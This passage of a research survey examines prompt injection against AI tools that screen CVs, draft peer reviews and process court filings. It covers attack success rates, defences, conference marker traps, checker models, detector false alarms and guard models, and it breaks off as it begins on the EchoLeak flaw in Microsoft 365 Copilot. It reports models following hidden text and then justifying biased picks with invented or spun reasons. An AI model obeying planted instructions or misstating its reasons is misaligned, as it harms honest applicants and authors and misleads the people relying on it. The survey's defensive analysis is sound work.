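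Asking the model for only a yes or no doesn't solve the problem. MiniMax-M3 shortlisted the backend engineer's CV every time, even with three required qualifications missing. When the model was asked for a score, the score at least fell for the weaker CV.

When a model compares candidates directly, the order of the CVs also affects the result. When Roy and colleagues presented two CVs, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time when it came first. To tell whether a line in a CV changed a ranking, an investigator therefore has to repeat the comparison with the CVs in different orders, as Baxi and colleagues did.

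### Whether the stated reasons reveal the cause

A score alone doesn't reveal its cause, but if the model also has to give reasons, a reviewer can compare them with the CV.

Roy and colleagues studied this by checking the reasons the models gave after attempts to reverse a decision. Some attempts used text in the CV, and others were requests from users without the necessary permission. In all 93 cases where the attempt succeeded, the reasons contained a new fault, such as describing a missing qualification as present. Among the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same, only eight had a new fault.

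The test nearly guaranteed the perfect result. Its hiring rule required certain qualifications, so a model that shortlisted someone without them had to misreport the CV or contradict its own decision. When employers use looser criteria, as many do, a model can justify a bad decision without stating anything plainly false.

In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) asked two versions of the open model Qwen 3 30B to choose among three invented candidates for a data science job and write a recommendation. One version answers directly, and the other reasons at length first. Both recommended the best candidate, who had a doctorate in computational linguistics. Wirth then hid an instruction in the CV of the weakest candidate, a business graduate who had worked as a supermarket cashier, and both versions recommended him instead.

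The standard version's justification cited Python experience that his CV didn't mention, which a recruiter could discover by reading the CV. The reasoning version's justification was that a native German speaker would fit in well at an office in Mannheim. This was much harder to refute, since he did speak German and cultural fit is a matter of opinion.

Wirth also tried a more complicated instruction to present specific weaknesses as strengths, including a mediocre degree grade. The standard version left the grade out. The reasoning version defended it, but also wrote that one of the candidate's basic skills had been "reframed as" something more impressive, which revealed the manipulation. In the simpler test, its reasoning text had included a plan to make this candidate look good and the others look bad, which would have given an employer who saved the text clear evidence.

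Wirth concludes that reasoning can make a model more vulnerable to such attacks. He doesn't have enough evidence for that, because he describes only one result for each version and instruction and reports no success rates. The study works well as a demonstration of possible failures, which is how he presents it.

### Comparing defences on CVs

A larger test suggests the opposite about reasoning. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a CV-screening benchmark from LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. They asked models to label each of 150 candidate-job pairs as no match, a potential match or a strong match. An injection succeeded if the label rose by at least one step.

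Injections succeeded about 95% of the time with GPT-5 Mini at its lowest reasoning setting and about 21% of the time at its highest. The two versions of Qwen3 8B showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Reasoning may make a model less likely to follow an injection but make its justification more convincing when it does.

The benchmark includes four kinds of injected text: a direct instruction, a hidden list of keywords, hidden work experience that was invented, and a false notice that the employer had relaxed the job requirements. Their effects sometimes differed widely. GPT-4o-mini raised the label in 12.6% of cases with the direct instruction and in 97.5% with the false notice. Testing a scorer with direct instructions alone could therefore make it appear much safer than it is.

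Mu and colleagues then compared two defences. The prompt-based one adds one rule to the model's instructions, telling it to reject anyone who tries to cheat. For the training-based one, Foreign Instruction Detection through Separation (FIDS), they took 10,000 general examples of a request with an accompanying text, inserted an unrelated instruction into the text, and trained the model to point out that instruction. They used no CVs in the training.

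| | No defence | Added rule | FIDS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of direct instruction | 30.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| Success of hidden keywords | 16.3% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Success of invented experience | 41.1% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Success of false notice about the job | 80.9% | 80.7% | 54.6% | 41.1% |
| Honest candidates accepted | 46.2% | 33.7% | 35.9% | 26.8% |

Averaged over the four kinds of text, the added rule lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points, FIDS by 15 and the two together by 26. FIDS worked better than the rule against the instruction and the false notice, but worse against keywords and invented experience. This makes sense because FIDS trains a model to recognise instructions that don't belong, and a list of skills doesn't contain any.

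The defences reduce honest applicants' chances much more than the paper's summary figures suggest. The paper reports that the combined defence increases false rejections by 19.4 percentage points and preserves 80.6% of the system's usefulness. But the undefended model accepted only 46.2% of honest applicants, and the combined defence lowered that to 26.8%, a 42% reduction. The rule alone reduced acceptances by 27%, and FIDS alone reduced them by 22%. Some of the apparent protection may come from the model becoming stricter with everyone, since a stricter model raises fewer labels.

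The defences also had clues that might be missing in practice. The benchmark kept the HTML code that hid the injected text, and some of the additions carried labels marking them as hidden skills or experience. Extracting text from a PDF would normally remove the signs of concealment, so the drop from 41.1% to 7.0% for invented experience could be much smaller in a pipeline that receives plain text.

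The benchmark shows that injection can help clearly unsuitable candidates as well as borderline ones. Three people with hiring experience independently labelled 61 pairs. All three gave the same label in only 20 cases, and in 19 of those they agreed that the candidate was not a match. Without injected text, the models agreed with them about 95% of the time. With it, the models raised the label in 42% of tests on these pairs, averaged over models and kinds of injection. Nineteen pairs is a small sample, however.

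### From one ranking to a whole pipeline

Baxi and colleagues tested a single ranking step with one job, two short sentences and two models. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and DeepSeek has since released V4, so neither is a current frontier model. Closed models followed very few of the instructions planted in ordinary web pages, although most of those instructions weren't written to influence a ranking.

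The newer models that Roy and colleagues tested were not reliably safer. Without protection, three of the four often followed instructions embedded in CVs. The paper reports a compliance rate of about 96%, which probably isn't an average over all four models, since one of them resisted. Marking the CV as outside content reduced the rate to below 6% in the best case. For GPT-OSS-120B, a written warning alone stopped every attack in the test. Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed the instructions even with both a warning and a marker between every two words of the CV.

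None of these experiments passes an injected CV through a summariser and then scores the summary. The summariser might drop a sentence of praise, or restate it as an assessment that the scorer weights more heavily than praise in the CV itself. Baxi and colleagues' rank gains don't show which is more common.

A test of such a chain would also need to account for errors that occur without an attacker. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, studied a system that rewrites a CV for a particular job, uses the new version to write interview questions, and gives feedback on the answers. With ordinary instructions and no injected text, 58 of 60 rewritten CVs contained at least one claim that the original didn't support, as did 18 of 20 from a newer model, Claude Fable 5. These rates may not apply to summaries, because rewriting a CV leaves more room for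 embellishment. But if a summariser sometimes invents qualifications unprompted, finding a false one in the summary of an injected CV doesn't prove that the injection caused it. Researchers would have to compare final scores from many runs of the whole chain, with and without the injected text.

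## Academic peer review: hidden instructions in submitted papers

In academic peer review, a person can normally check a model's output before it affects a decision. A journal or conference sends each submitted paper, usually a PDF, to several researchers. Each writes a report, often with a score, and an editor or conference chair decides whether to accept the paper. Some reviewers upload the PDF to a chatbot and ask it to draft the report. No retriever filters the paper, so the chatbot receives any hidden text its PDF reader extracts, but the reviewer can still compare the draft with the paper and correct it. At one large conference in 2026, hundreds of reviewers submitted reports containing phrases specified in hidden instructions to a model.

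### Eighteen preprints

The first cases to attract wide attention were on arXiv, a public archive of preprints, which are manuscripts not yet peer reviewed. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) identified 17 preprints with hidden instructions for AI tools to give a good review. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States. Most were computer science papers, and the authors had hidden the instructions with white letters or tiny fonts.

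Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, confirmed the report and found one more paper. He sorted the 18 hidden prompts into four types.

| Type | Papers | What the hidden text asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | Only praise, in some cases with no mention of faults |
| Acceptance | 3 | A recommendation to accept the paper, with three reasons supplied |
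| Combined | 2 | Both of the above |
| Detailed outline | 3 | Four strengths to emphasise and four minor faults to mention |

The detailed outline is probably the hardest to notice in a finished report, because the report would include complaints about formatting or missing experimental details and so look like an ordinary favourable review. A report with no criticism might make an editor suspicious.

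Seven of the ten papers in the first group had identical hidden sentences, and the combined version joins two of the other prompts. Lin takes the repetition as a sign that authors copied the text from one another instead of writing their own.

Lin calls 18 a lower bound. He searched for phrases typical of such prompts, so he would have missed unusual wording. Authors could also have hidden text in the version they submitted for review and deleted it before posting the paper publicly. Conference submission systems are private, so he could not check for this. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint sites, and Lin found no cases in published papers as of 7 July 2025.

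A case in a published paper came to light later that year. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation* reports that Taylor & Francis withdrew an article from a biomedical engineering journal because it contained a hidden request for a positive review. The authors confirmed that they had added the request when they revised the manuscript. It was in the data availability statement, and readers found it after publication. The retraction shows that white text can pass through a journal's whole process unnoticed, but it doesn't show that any reviewer used a model or that the request affected the decision.

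### Whether the prompts were traps

Researchers whose papers contained hidden instructions disagreed about the practice when they spoke to Nikkei Asia. An associate professor at KAIST called the hidden text inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A professor at Waseda defended the practice as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many conferences ban reviewers from using AI to evaluate papers, and text that only a model would normally read could discourage reviewers from breaking that rule.

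Lin replies that a real trap would use a neutral or obviously wrong instruction, such as a request to review a different paper. The resulting report would expose the reviewer without helping the author. All 18 prompts instead asked for something that would benefit the author.

A request for praise is also a poor trap because human reviewers sometimes write entirely positive reports, so the author couldn't tell from such a report that a model had written it. An author who did suspect a model would have to report a favourable review and might lose an acceptance. The professor may still have been sincere, since a badly designed trap isn't proof of bad faith. Lin allows for motives ranging from naive copying to calculated manipulation, and classifies hiding instructions as a questionable research practice, a category that covers concealed, self-serving conduct without requiring proof of intent.

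Journals' rules were also inconsistent. Lin cites a survey of the top 100 medical journals in which 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. A reviewer could therefore use a chatbot legitimately at one journal and break the rules by doing the same at another. The "lazy reviewer" defence fails where such use is allowed, because the hidden text would mislead a reviewer who had done nothing wrong.

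### How often chatbots follow hidden text in papers

Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, ran 5,600 experiments with ChatGPT and Gemini. They used papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences, that appeared before November 2022, when capable language models weren't yet widely available. They placed several kinds of hidden text at different positions in each paper. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%.

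Instructions near the start of a paper consistently had more influence, but in Yin and colleagues' tests of rerankers, Qwen3 models were more likely to follow an instruction at the end of a passage. A tool that checked only one part of a document would therefore be a weak safeguard.

These percentages measure how often the chatbots followed instructions, not how often a bad paper would get a good review. Torrielli and colleagues report that hidden text can reliably change a review's tone and recommendation. They also point out that conference organisers can use the same method to mark reviews written by AI. *Publish to Perish* (2025), whose main experiments used 26 papers, similarly separates hidden text meant to raise a rating from hidden text meant to expose or discourage AI reviewing.

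A hidden instruction to include a harmless marker phrase is easier for a model to follow than one to praise a weak paper. The model can include the phrase and still write an honest review, but praising the paper may conflict directly with the reviewer's request. Lin's own small, informal test suggests that the wording of that request matters, because hidden prompts had no effect when he explicitly asked the model for a negative review or critical comments. A high success rate for markers is therefore weak evidence that attempts to raise a rating would work equally well.

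The effect of hidden prompts is also hard to measure when a model already recommends accepting most papers. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) found that simple hidden prompts could raise the acceptance rate to 100%, but many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without them, so the prompts could add less than five percentage points for those models. Review scores leave more room for change, and Lin cites earlier research in which injected text raised them from 5.34 to 7.99.

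Assodigitale's *Università di Torino*, an Italian news article, gives a success rate of up to 99% for the work by Torrielli and colleagues. That is a maximum, so the averages of 78% and 86% are a better guide to the usual result.

Even the averages are far above the 1.6% that Khodayari and colleagues measured for instructions on ordinary web pages, probably because instructions in papers address the exact task a reviewer is likely to request.

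### Markers hidden by conference organisers

In 2026, ICML used hidden text to find reviewers who had broken its rules on AI. Its Policy A banned language models from every stage of reviewing, while its Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reports. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said either was acceptable.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) is the organisers' own account and the main source for what followed. The organisers first compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases. For each submitted paper, they picked two at random and hid an instruction in the PDF for any model to include both phrases in its review. They then searched the reviews for the phrases assigned to each paper and checked every match by hand.

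The random choice protects honest reviewers from coincidence. The number of possible pairs is:

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

If a reviewer who has never used a model happens to write ten phrases from the dictionary, those phrases form 45 pairs. The chance that one of these pairs matches the pair assigned to the paper is 45 in 14.4 billion, or about one in 320 million. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at one in 10,000.

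| What the organisers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged reviews under Policy A | 795 |
| Reviewers who submitted them | 506 |
| Reviewers with more than half of their reviews flagged | 51 |
| Flagged reviewers whose own submissions were rejected | 398 |
| Papers rejected | 497 |

The last two rows reflect a rule that made one author of a submission responsible for reviewing other people's papers. If that person broke Policy A, the organisers rejected the submission. The other 108 flagged reviewers weren't reviewing on behalf of an active submission. The rejected papers made up about 2% of all submissions. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* gives this as 2% of authors, which is a different measure because a paper can have many authors and an author can have several papers.

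ICML's *LLM Policy* exempts inadvertent use of language models in tools such as web search and grammar checkers. These tools shouldn't have caused false flags, since a grammar checker that receives only the reviewer's report doesn't receive the paper's hidden instruction.

For each flagged review, the reviewer probably gave the PDF to a model, which followed the hidden instruction and included both phrases in its output. The reviewer had the last chance to remove the phrases but submitted the report with them still in it. There were 795 such reviews, all from reviewers who had agreed not to use a model at all.

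That is good evidence that people don't reliably remove injected text, but it applies best to text that looks ordinary. The organisers designed the markers to be subtle, and even a careful reader of the draft could have found both phrases unremarkable. A reviewer who had read the paper would be more likely to notice a false statement about its results. Vague praise for the paper's novelty or rigour could be harder to notice because, like the markers, it sounds like part of a normal review.

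### What the count leaves out

The 795 flagged reviews were about 1% of all the reviews at ICML, including those under Policy B. Organisers took action only over Policy A, so the rate among reviewers who had promised not to use a model must have been higher. Agarwal and colleagues don't give the total number of Policy A reviews, which is needed to calculate it.

Many uses of AI would also have escaped detection. A reviewer could find and delete the instruction, rewrite the draft, or ask the model about the paper without copying its answer. The method was public for almost the entire review period. In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, so models would sometimes have ignored it. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless cases.

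Estimates from other conferences are much higher. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, the research behind ICML's method, cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024 involved help from AI. Semafor mentions a 2025 conference where 21% of reviews were probably AI-generated. These figures can't be compared directly with ICML's 1%, because the conferences had different rules and "help from AI" can include polishing a report that a person wrote. But they give no reason to think the markers caught most of the AI use.

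The count can't show how often reviewers remove injected text either. The number of flagged reviews depends on three things:

flagged reviews = reviews drafted from the PDF × share in which the model adds the phrases × share in which the reviewer leaves them in

Suppose chatbots add the phrases to 80% of the reports they draft. ICML would have flagged 800 reports if reviewers had used chatbots to draft 1,000 and changed nothing, or if they had used them to draft 10,000 and removed the phrases from nine-tenths of the affected reports. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need the chatbots' drafts as well as the submitted reports.

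A flag is also weak evidence of a review's quality. Agarwal and colleagues say they aren't judging quality or intentions. A flagged reviewer might have read nothing, or might have read the paper closely and used a model only to organise their notes.

Only 51 of the 506 reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged. The rest may have used a model for only some papers, or used it for all of them and edited most of the reports. The average of about 1.6 flagged reviews per reviewer fits either explanation.

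### When a reviewer notices the text

NeurIPS also hid instructions in papers submitted to its 2026 meeting before sending them to reviewers. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that some reviewers found the instructions. One of them, Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents, which made some of the hidden text visible. He assumed that the authors had put it there and rejected the paper, but withdrew his objection after finding similar text in a second paper and reading a discussion of it online.

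Auer did what a careful human reader should do and still reached the wrong conclusion, because the text didn't show who had written it. Detectors can't tell who wrote it either, so a conference that scans submissions for hidden instructions has to do so before adding its own, or it will flag every paper.

Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing, and in the version of her own paper that NeurIPS had prepared for reviewers. The prompts asked for phrases such as "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer could easily write. If the phrases were the same across papers, NeurIPS would lose the protection that ICML got from assigning each paper a random pair of phrases. The organisers declined to discuss details because this would make the method less effective. They said they were telling reviewers who noticed the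 prompts not to penalise the papers.

Auer objects that setting a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that peer review depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, considers hidden prompts workable and points to the hundreds of reviewers they exposed. Both can be right, since the ICML markers revealed real violations of a rule reviewers had accepted, while at NeurIPS an author nearly lost a fair review because of the organisers' own text.

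Lin suggests another kind of marker, in which the hidden instruction tells the model to replace certain letters with lookalikes, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". The reviewer wouldn't see the change even when reading carefully, but a search program could find the unusual characters. Retyping or paraphrasing the report would remove them.

Some conferences now officially use a model in peer review. Lin describes how AAAI, another large AI conference, began giving every paper an AI-generated review for its 2026 meeting, in addition to the human ones. The AI review has no score, and senior organisers receive it first. Lin favours this kind of controlled use over a ban that reviewers ignore. This approach sends every paper to a model, so hidden text can reach one even if no reviewer uses a chatbot. But the organisers choose the model and its instructions, and they can check each PDF before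 the model receives it.

### Three court filings

In 2026, courts also received filings with hidden instructions. In Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself, sued the company in the Connecticut Superior Court over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, he put instructions throughout a filing in 3-point white type. He told any AI model to agree with his arguments and help reverse a decision by the court's chief clerk, who had denied an earlier request.

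Judge Walter Spader was reading the case on paper when he noticed unusual white space where the invisible text took up room, according to Bush and Gray's *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (2026). On 6 August, he ruled that Elliott had violated the requirement to certify that a filing is made in good faith. Bush and Gray believe this is the first US decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court. As a penalty, Elliott lost the right to file documents electronically, according to Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight*.

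The hidden text had no model to influence because the court doesn't use AI, according to OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The case shows that a person can sometimes detect hidden text from the layout alone. This would be harder if the text fitted into an ordinary margin or the gap between two paragraphs.

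A worker's petition to a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, contained a hidden instruction telling AI systems to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge its documents. The court used Galileu, an AI tool built by TRT-RS, a regional labour court in the south of the country. TRT-RS's *Galileo* (2026) reports that the tool detected the instruction, alerted the user and kept the hidden text out of its own processing. The judge then examined the text himself before ruling. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), a law firm's summary of the ruling, says that he fined two lawyers.

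Galileu caught a second case. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) describes how a hidden prompt in a document filed with the regional labour court in Bahia also led to fines. Two detections don't show how many hidden prompts the tool misses or how often it raises false alarms, and the court that built it gives neither figure in its account.

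The Parauapebas instruction seems better suited to a model helping the employer's lawyers write a defence than to the court's AI, because it is normally the defendant who contests a petition, not the judge. Mintz and the regional court both describe it as an attempt to manipulate the court's AI. In this case the employer did not respond to the claim, and the judge upheld part of it on that basis, according to an article published by OAB-MT, the bar association of the state of Mato Grosso. Galileu's check at the court would not have protected the employer's lawyers if they had given the petition to an ordinary chatbot.

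## Why a second model checking the output may miss the injection

At ICML, hundreds of reviewers submitted reviews containing phrases that a hidden instruction had put into their drafts. In the hiring pipeline, a model does the last check, approving or rejecting each result from the summary and score alone. The mistakes it can find depend largely on which documents the employer gives it, even though it had no part in writing the summary and its only task is to find mistakes.

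### A checker that receives only the output

Suppose the injected line leads the summariser to describe the candidate with three years' experience as an outstanding match, and the scorer to give a 9. Another candidate, with ten years' experience and an honest CV, gets the same summary and score. The evidence that separates them is in their CVs, which the checker doesn't receive, so it has to treat them alike. A more capable model would have to do the same.

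The likelihood ratio measures how much an output reveals about whether the CV behind it contains an injection:

likelihood ratio = P(output | injection) / P(output | no injection)

P(output | injection) is the probability of getting this output from a CV that contains an injection, and P(output | no injection) is the probability of getting it from a CV that doesn't. Multiplying the odds of an injection by the ratio of the first probability to the second gives the odds after reading the output. If 1% of CVs contain injections, the odds start at 1 to 99. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay there, so reading the output doesn't help the checker detect an injection.

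A high score will usually have a ratio somewhat above 1, because people inject text to get high scores. Suppose half of all injected CVs earn a 9 and a glowing summary, compared with a tenth of honest CVs. The ratio is then 5, the odds become 5 to 99, and the chance of an injection is just under 5%. An employer who rejected everyone with that output would turn away about 20 honest candidates for each one who injected text, and many of those 20 would be among the best applicants.

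Other outputs are much stronger evidence of an injection. A summary of a CV with no injection almost never contains an order to a language model, so a copied instruction has a very high likelihood ratio. The wording that gave away Wirth's reasoning model was a subtler clue of the same kind.

The checker can also compare the summary with the score. The summariser and the scorer process the CV separately, so the injected line may influence only one of them. If the summary correctly reports three years' experience, a score of 9 for a job that requires eight years should look wrong to a checker that has the job description. If the line influences both models, the mismatch disappears, much as Gibney's summaries of the altered invoice contained no contradiction.

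### Comparing the summary with the CV

The employer could also give the checker the CV and ask whether it supports the summary. This comparison would reveal a summary that claims eight years' experience when the CV lists three. It would also reveal qualifications that a summariser invented without any attacker, as models often did in Takano's study of rewritten CVs.

A summary can still mislead through omission. If it describes the candidate's skills accurately but leaves out the length of their experience, a checker that tests the sentences one by one will approve it, because the CV supports each of them. To find the gap, the checker has to start from the job's requirements and look in the CV for information about each one, which nearly repeats the scorer's work.

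Comparing the summary with the CV doesn't help when the false statement is in the CV itself. Suppose the candidate hides an invented certificate in white text and the summariser repeats it. The summary matches its source, so the checker approves it. More than 90% of the hidden text in hireEZ's CVs was claims and keywords, so this may be the more common problem.

| What the injected text does | Checker with summary and score | Checker that also has the CV |
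|---|---|---|
| The summary repeats an instruction | Can find it | Can find it |
| The summary invents experience | Likely to miss it | Can find it |
| The summary omits a weakness | Likely to miss it | Finds it only by checking each requirement |
| The summary repeats a false claim from the CV | Likely to miss it | Likely to approve it |

Detectors that inspect documents before the main model uses them have the same trouble with false claims. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a model of about half a billion parameters to classify a user's question and the retrieved text together as safe, suspicious or malicious. Rai then tested it on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a public benchmark. Each passage contained a fabricated answer but no instruction. The detector flagged two of the 300, and a keyword filter flagged none.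 Before training, the same model flagged 14.3%, so training it to find instructions seems to have made it less suspicious of false claims.

Rai treats this result as a limit on the detector's scope and recommends a separate check of factual consistency. For a CV, that check would need evidence from outside the document, such as a register of certificates or a former employer. A second model that has only the CV can flag a claim that is implausible or inconsistent with the rest, but it can't establish whether a believable claim is true.

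### When the checker reads the injected text too

Once the checker has the CV, it also has the candidate's line, and it could follow that line just as the scorer did.

Suppose such lines mislead the scorer in 20% of the CVs that contain them, and mislead the checker in 20% as well. An injection succeeds only if it misleads both. If the two failures are independent, this happens in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of cases. If the same CVs mislead both models, it happens in 20% of cases and the checker adds no protection. Between these extremes, the rate depends on the correlation ρ, which is 0 when the failures are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together:

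P(both misled) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 0.2, the results for 1,000 injected CVs are as follows.

| Correlation between failures | Both models misled | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 120 |
| 1 | 20% | 200 |

The two models' failures are probably somewhat correlated because both process the same words. If an injected line was hidden in white text and text extraction discarded the color, neither model can tell that the line was hidden. A line that is unusually effective against one model may also be effective against another, especially if they share a developer or much of their training data.

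Giving the checker a different task can weaken this correlation. A request for a high score directly affects a model that scores the CV, but has less effect on a model asked whether the CV contains text addressed to an AI system. In the tests at Indeed by Augey and colleagues, GPT-5 found 99% of the hidden instructions when asked to look for them. An employer therefore gains more from a checker that searches for injections than from one that scores the candidate again.

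A second model adds little protection when both models fail very often, even if their failures are independent. Torrielli and colleagues found that ChatGPT followed hidden instructions in papers in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. If these rates applied to one set of papers, both chatbots would fail on at least 64% of them, because the two rates add up to 164%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 67%.

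### How often models make the same mistakes

Evidence from ordinary questions suggests that we shouldn't assume two models make mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' mistakes on two large collections of test results and one set of CVs, and found substantial agreement between models even when both were wrong. Two Llama models from Meta gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one is based on a close relative of the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of all the questions.

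More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Choosing a better model for each stage could therefore reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones more likely to coincide. Using a scorer and a checker from different companies may help, but it doesn't guarantee different errors, as with the Google and Writer models.

Adding more models and taking a vote has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote among 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote was correct on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models probably lowered the vote's accuracy, but independent errors would largely have cancelled out. If 15 independent models were each right 80% of the time, their majority would be correct on more than 99% of questions.

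These studies measured mistakes on untampered questions, so they don't show how often one injected CV would mislead two models. Agreeing on a wrong answer is also different from failing on the same documents. Still, the studies suggest that the 4% in the hiring example is too low. An employer can measure the real figure by running both models on the same injected CVs and counting how often both fail, instead of multiplying their separate failure rates.

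In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. That suggests a stricter rule for an employer with several checkers: hold back any result that even one of them rejects. The rule would catch more injections, but it would also raise more false alarms. If each of 15 checkers independently rejected 3% of honest candidates' results, the rule would hold back 37% of them.

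### Why most alarms can be false

Even a 3% error rate on honest CVs is a problem when injections are rare. Suppose an employer runs a detector on 10,000 CVs, of which 1% contain injections. The detector catches 95% of the injected CVs and wrongly flags 3% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected CVs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest CVs | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
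| All CVs | 392 | 9,608 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 392 flagged CVs, or about 24%, contain an injection. The detector wrongly flags a small share of honest CVs, but there are 99 times as many honest CVs as injected ones. For half of the flagged CVs to contain an injection, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest CVs.

As injections become rarer, a larger share of the detector's alarms are false. Hidden instructions, as opposed to hidden claims, appeared in roughly one in 1,400 of hireEZ's CVs. At that rate, 10,000 CVs would include about seven with hidden instructions, and the detector would raise about 300 false alarms. At Indeed's minimum estimate of 0.01%, only one of the 10,000 CVs would contain an injection, and the detector would raise about the same number of false alarms.

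Whether this matters depends on what the employer does with flagged CVs. If the system rejects them automatically, it turns away about three honest applicants for every one whose CV contains an injection. If a recruiter reads them, the recruiter checks 392 CVs instead of 10,000, and those include 95 of the 100 with injections. For the 200 CVs in the hiring pipeline, the recruiter would expect to read about eight.

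A second detector could reduce false alarms if the employer acted only when both detectors flagged a CV. If the second were as accurate as the first and their errors were independent, the pair would flag about 90 injected CVs and only nine honest ones. But correlated errors affect false alarms too. A CV from someone who writes instructions for screening software might set off both detectors for the same reason. If both always flagged the same honest CVs, all 297 false alarms would remain.

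The proportion of injected documents in a test also affects how good a detector appears to be. F1, the combined measure of precision and recall, shows this effect. Its formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The hypothetical detector has an F1 of 96% on a test with equal numbers of injected and honest CVs. On the 10,000 CVs above, its F1 is 39%, although its error rate on each kind of CV is the same.

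### Guard models on product listings

Yin and colleagues tested three published guard models, which are general-purpose detectors, on the altered product listings from their search experiment: Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2, and Qwen3Guard from the Qwen family. They also trained their own version of Prompt Guard 2 on examples of the seven attacks. The table gives F1 on equal numbers of altered and clean listings.

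| Added text | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Prompt Guard 2 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed override | 21.0% | 1.5% | 95.6% | 98.6% |
| Review-style | 11.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 98.1% |
| Reasoning-style | 11.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 98.6% |
| TAP | 19.7% | 42.3% | 0.0% | 95.4% |
| Gradient-based, three methods | 21.4% to 73.8% | 1.0% to 1.5% | 1.0% to 80.6% | 90.4% to 98.6% |

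Before the extra training, Prompt Guard 2 was best at finding injected text that did little harm. It found almost none of the review-style and reasoning-style text, the two kinds that most often got products recommended. An employer or shop that tested it only on override text would have reasonably but wrongly trusted it.

Prompt Guard 2 missed TAP completely, although that method can produce direct orders to promote a product, so the distinction between instructions and claims doesn't fully explain what the detector catches. Yin and colleagues attribute its successes to explicit signs of injection in the override text and in one of the gradient-based methods. A detector trained on known attacks may therefore recognise orders written in one way and miss others.

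After training on listings from 104 searches, the detector averaged 96.9% across the seven attacks when tested on new searches. That is a strong result for a small model, and it shows that the review and reasoning styles leave patterns a detector can learn. But training and testing used the same seven attack methods, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would do on an eighth. An attacker with access to a detector can also look for gaps by testing new wording against it.

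The clean examples also make the task easier than it might be in a real shop, because each is an ordinary listing from before anyone altered it. The detector may have learned that a listing with a buying guide is suspicious. That would work well in this test but could penalise an honest seller who includes one.

When the test used a more realistic mix of roughly one altered listing to nine clean ones, the trained detector's average F1 fell to 81.2%, and about 29% of its alarms were false. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the mix, not to a tendency to flag clean listings. Their figures mostly support this. In the balanced test, about 2.8% of alarms were false. If the detector wrongly flagged clean listings at the same rate with nine times as many of them, about 20% of its alarms would be false, so the rest of the increase must have another cause. The detector may have wrongly flagged clean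 listings more often in this test, or the mix may have been more uneven than one to nine.

Injected documents would make up a far smaller share of a CV collection than of the balanced test. If 1% of the CVs contained injections and the detector performed as well as it did in that test, about 74% of its alarms would be false. The hypothetical detector in the previous example is therefore about as accurate as this one was on attacks it had trained on.

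### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way past all of the several protective layers in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. They called the flaw EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email that caused Copilot to reveal internal data when the employee later asked it a question. The employee didn't have to open an attachment or click a link.

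Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe three layers that should have prevented this:

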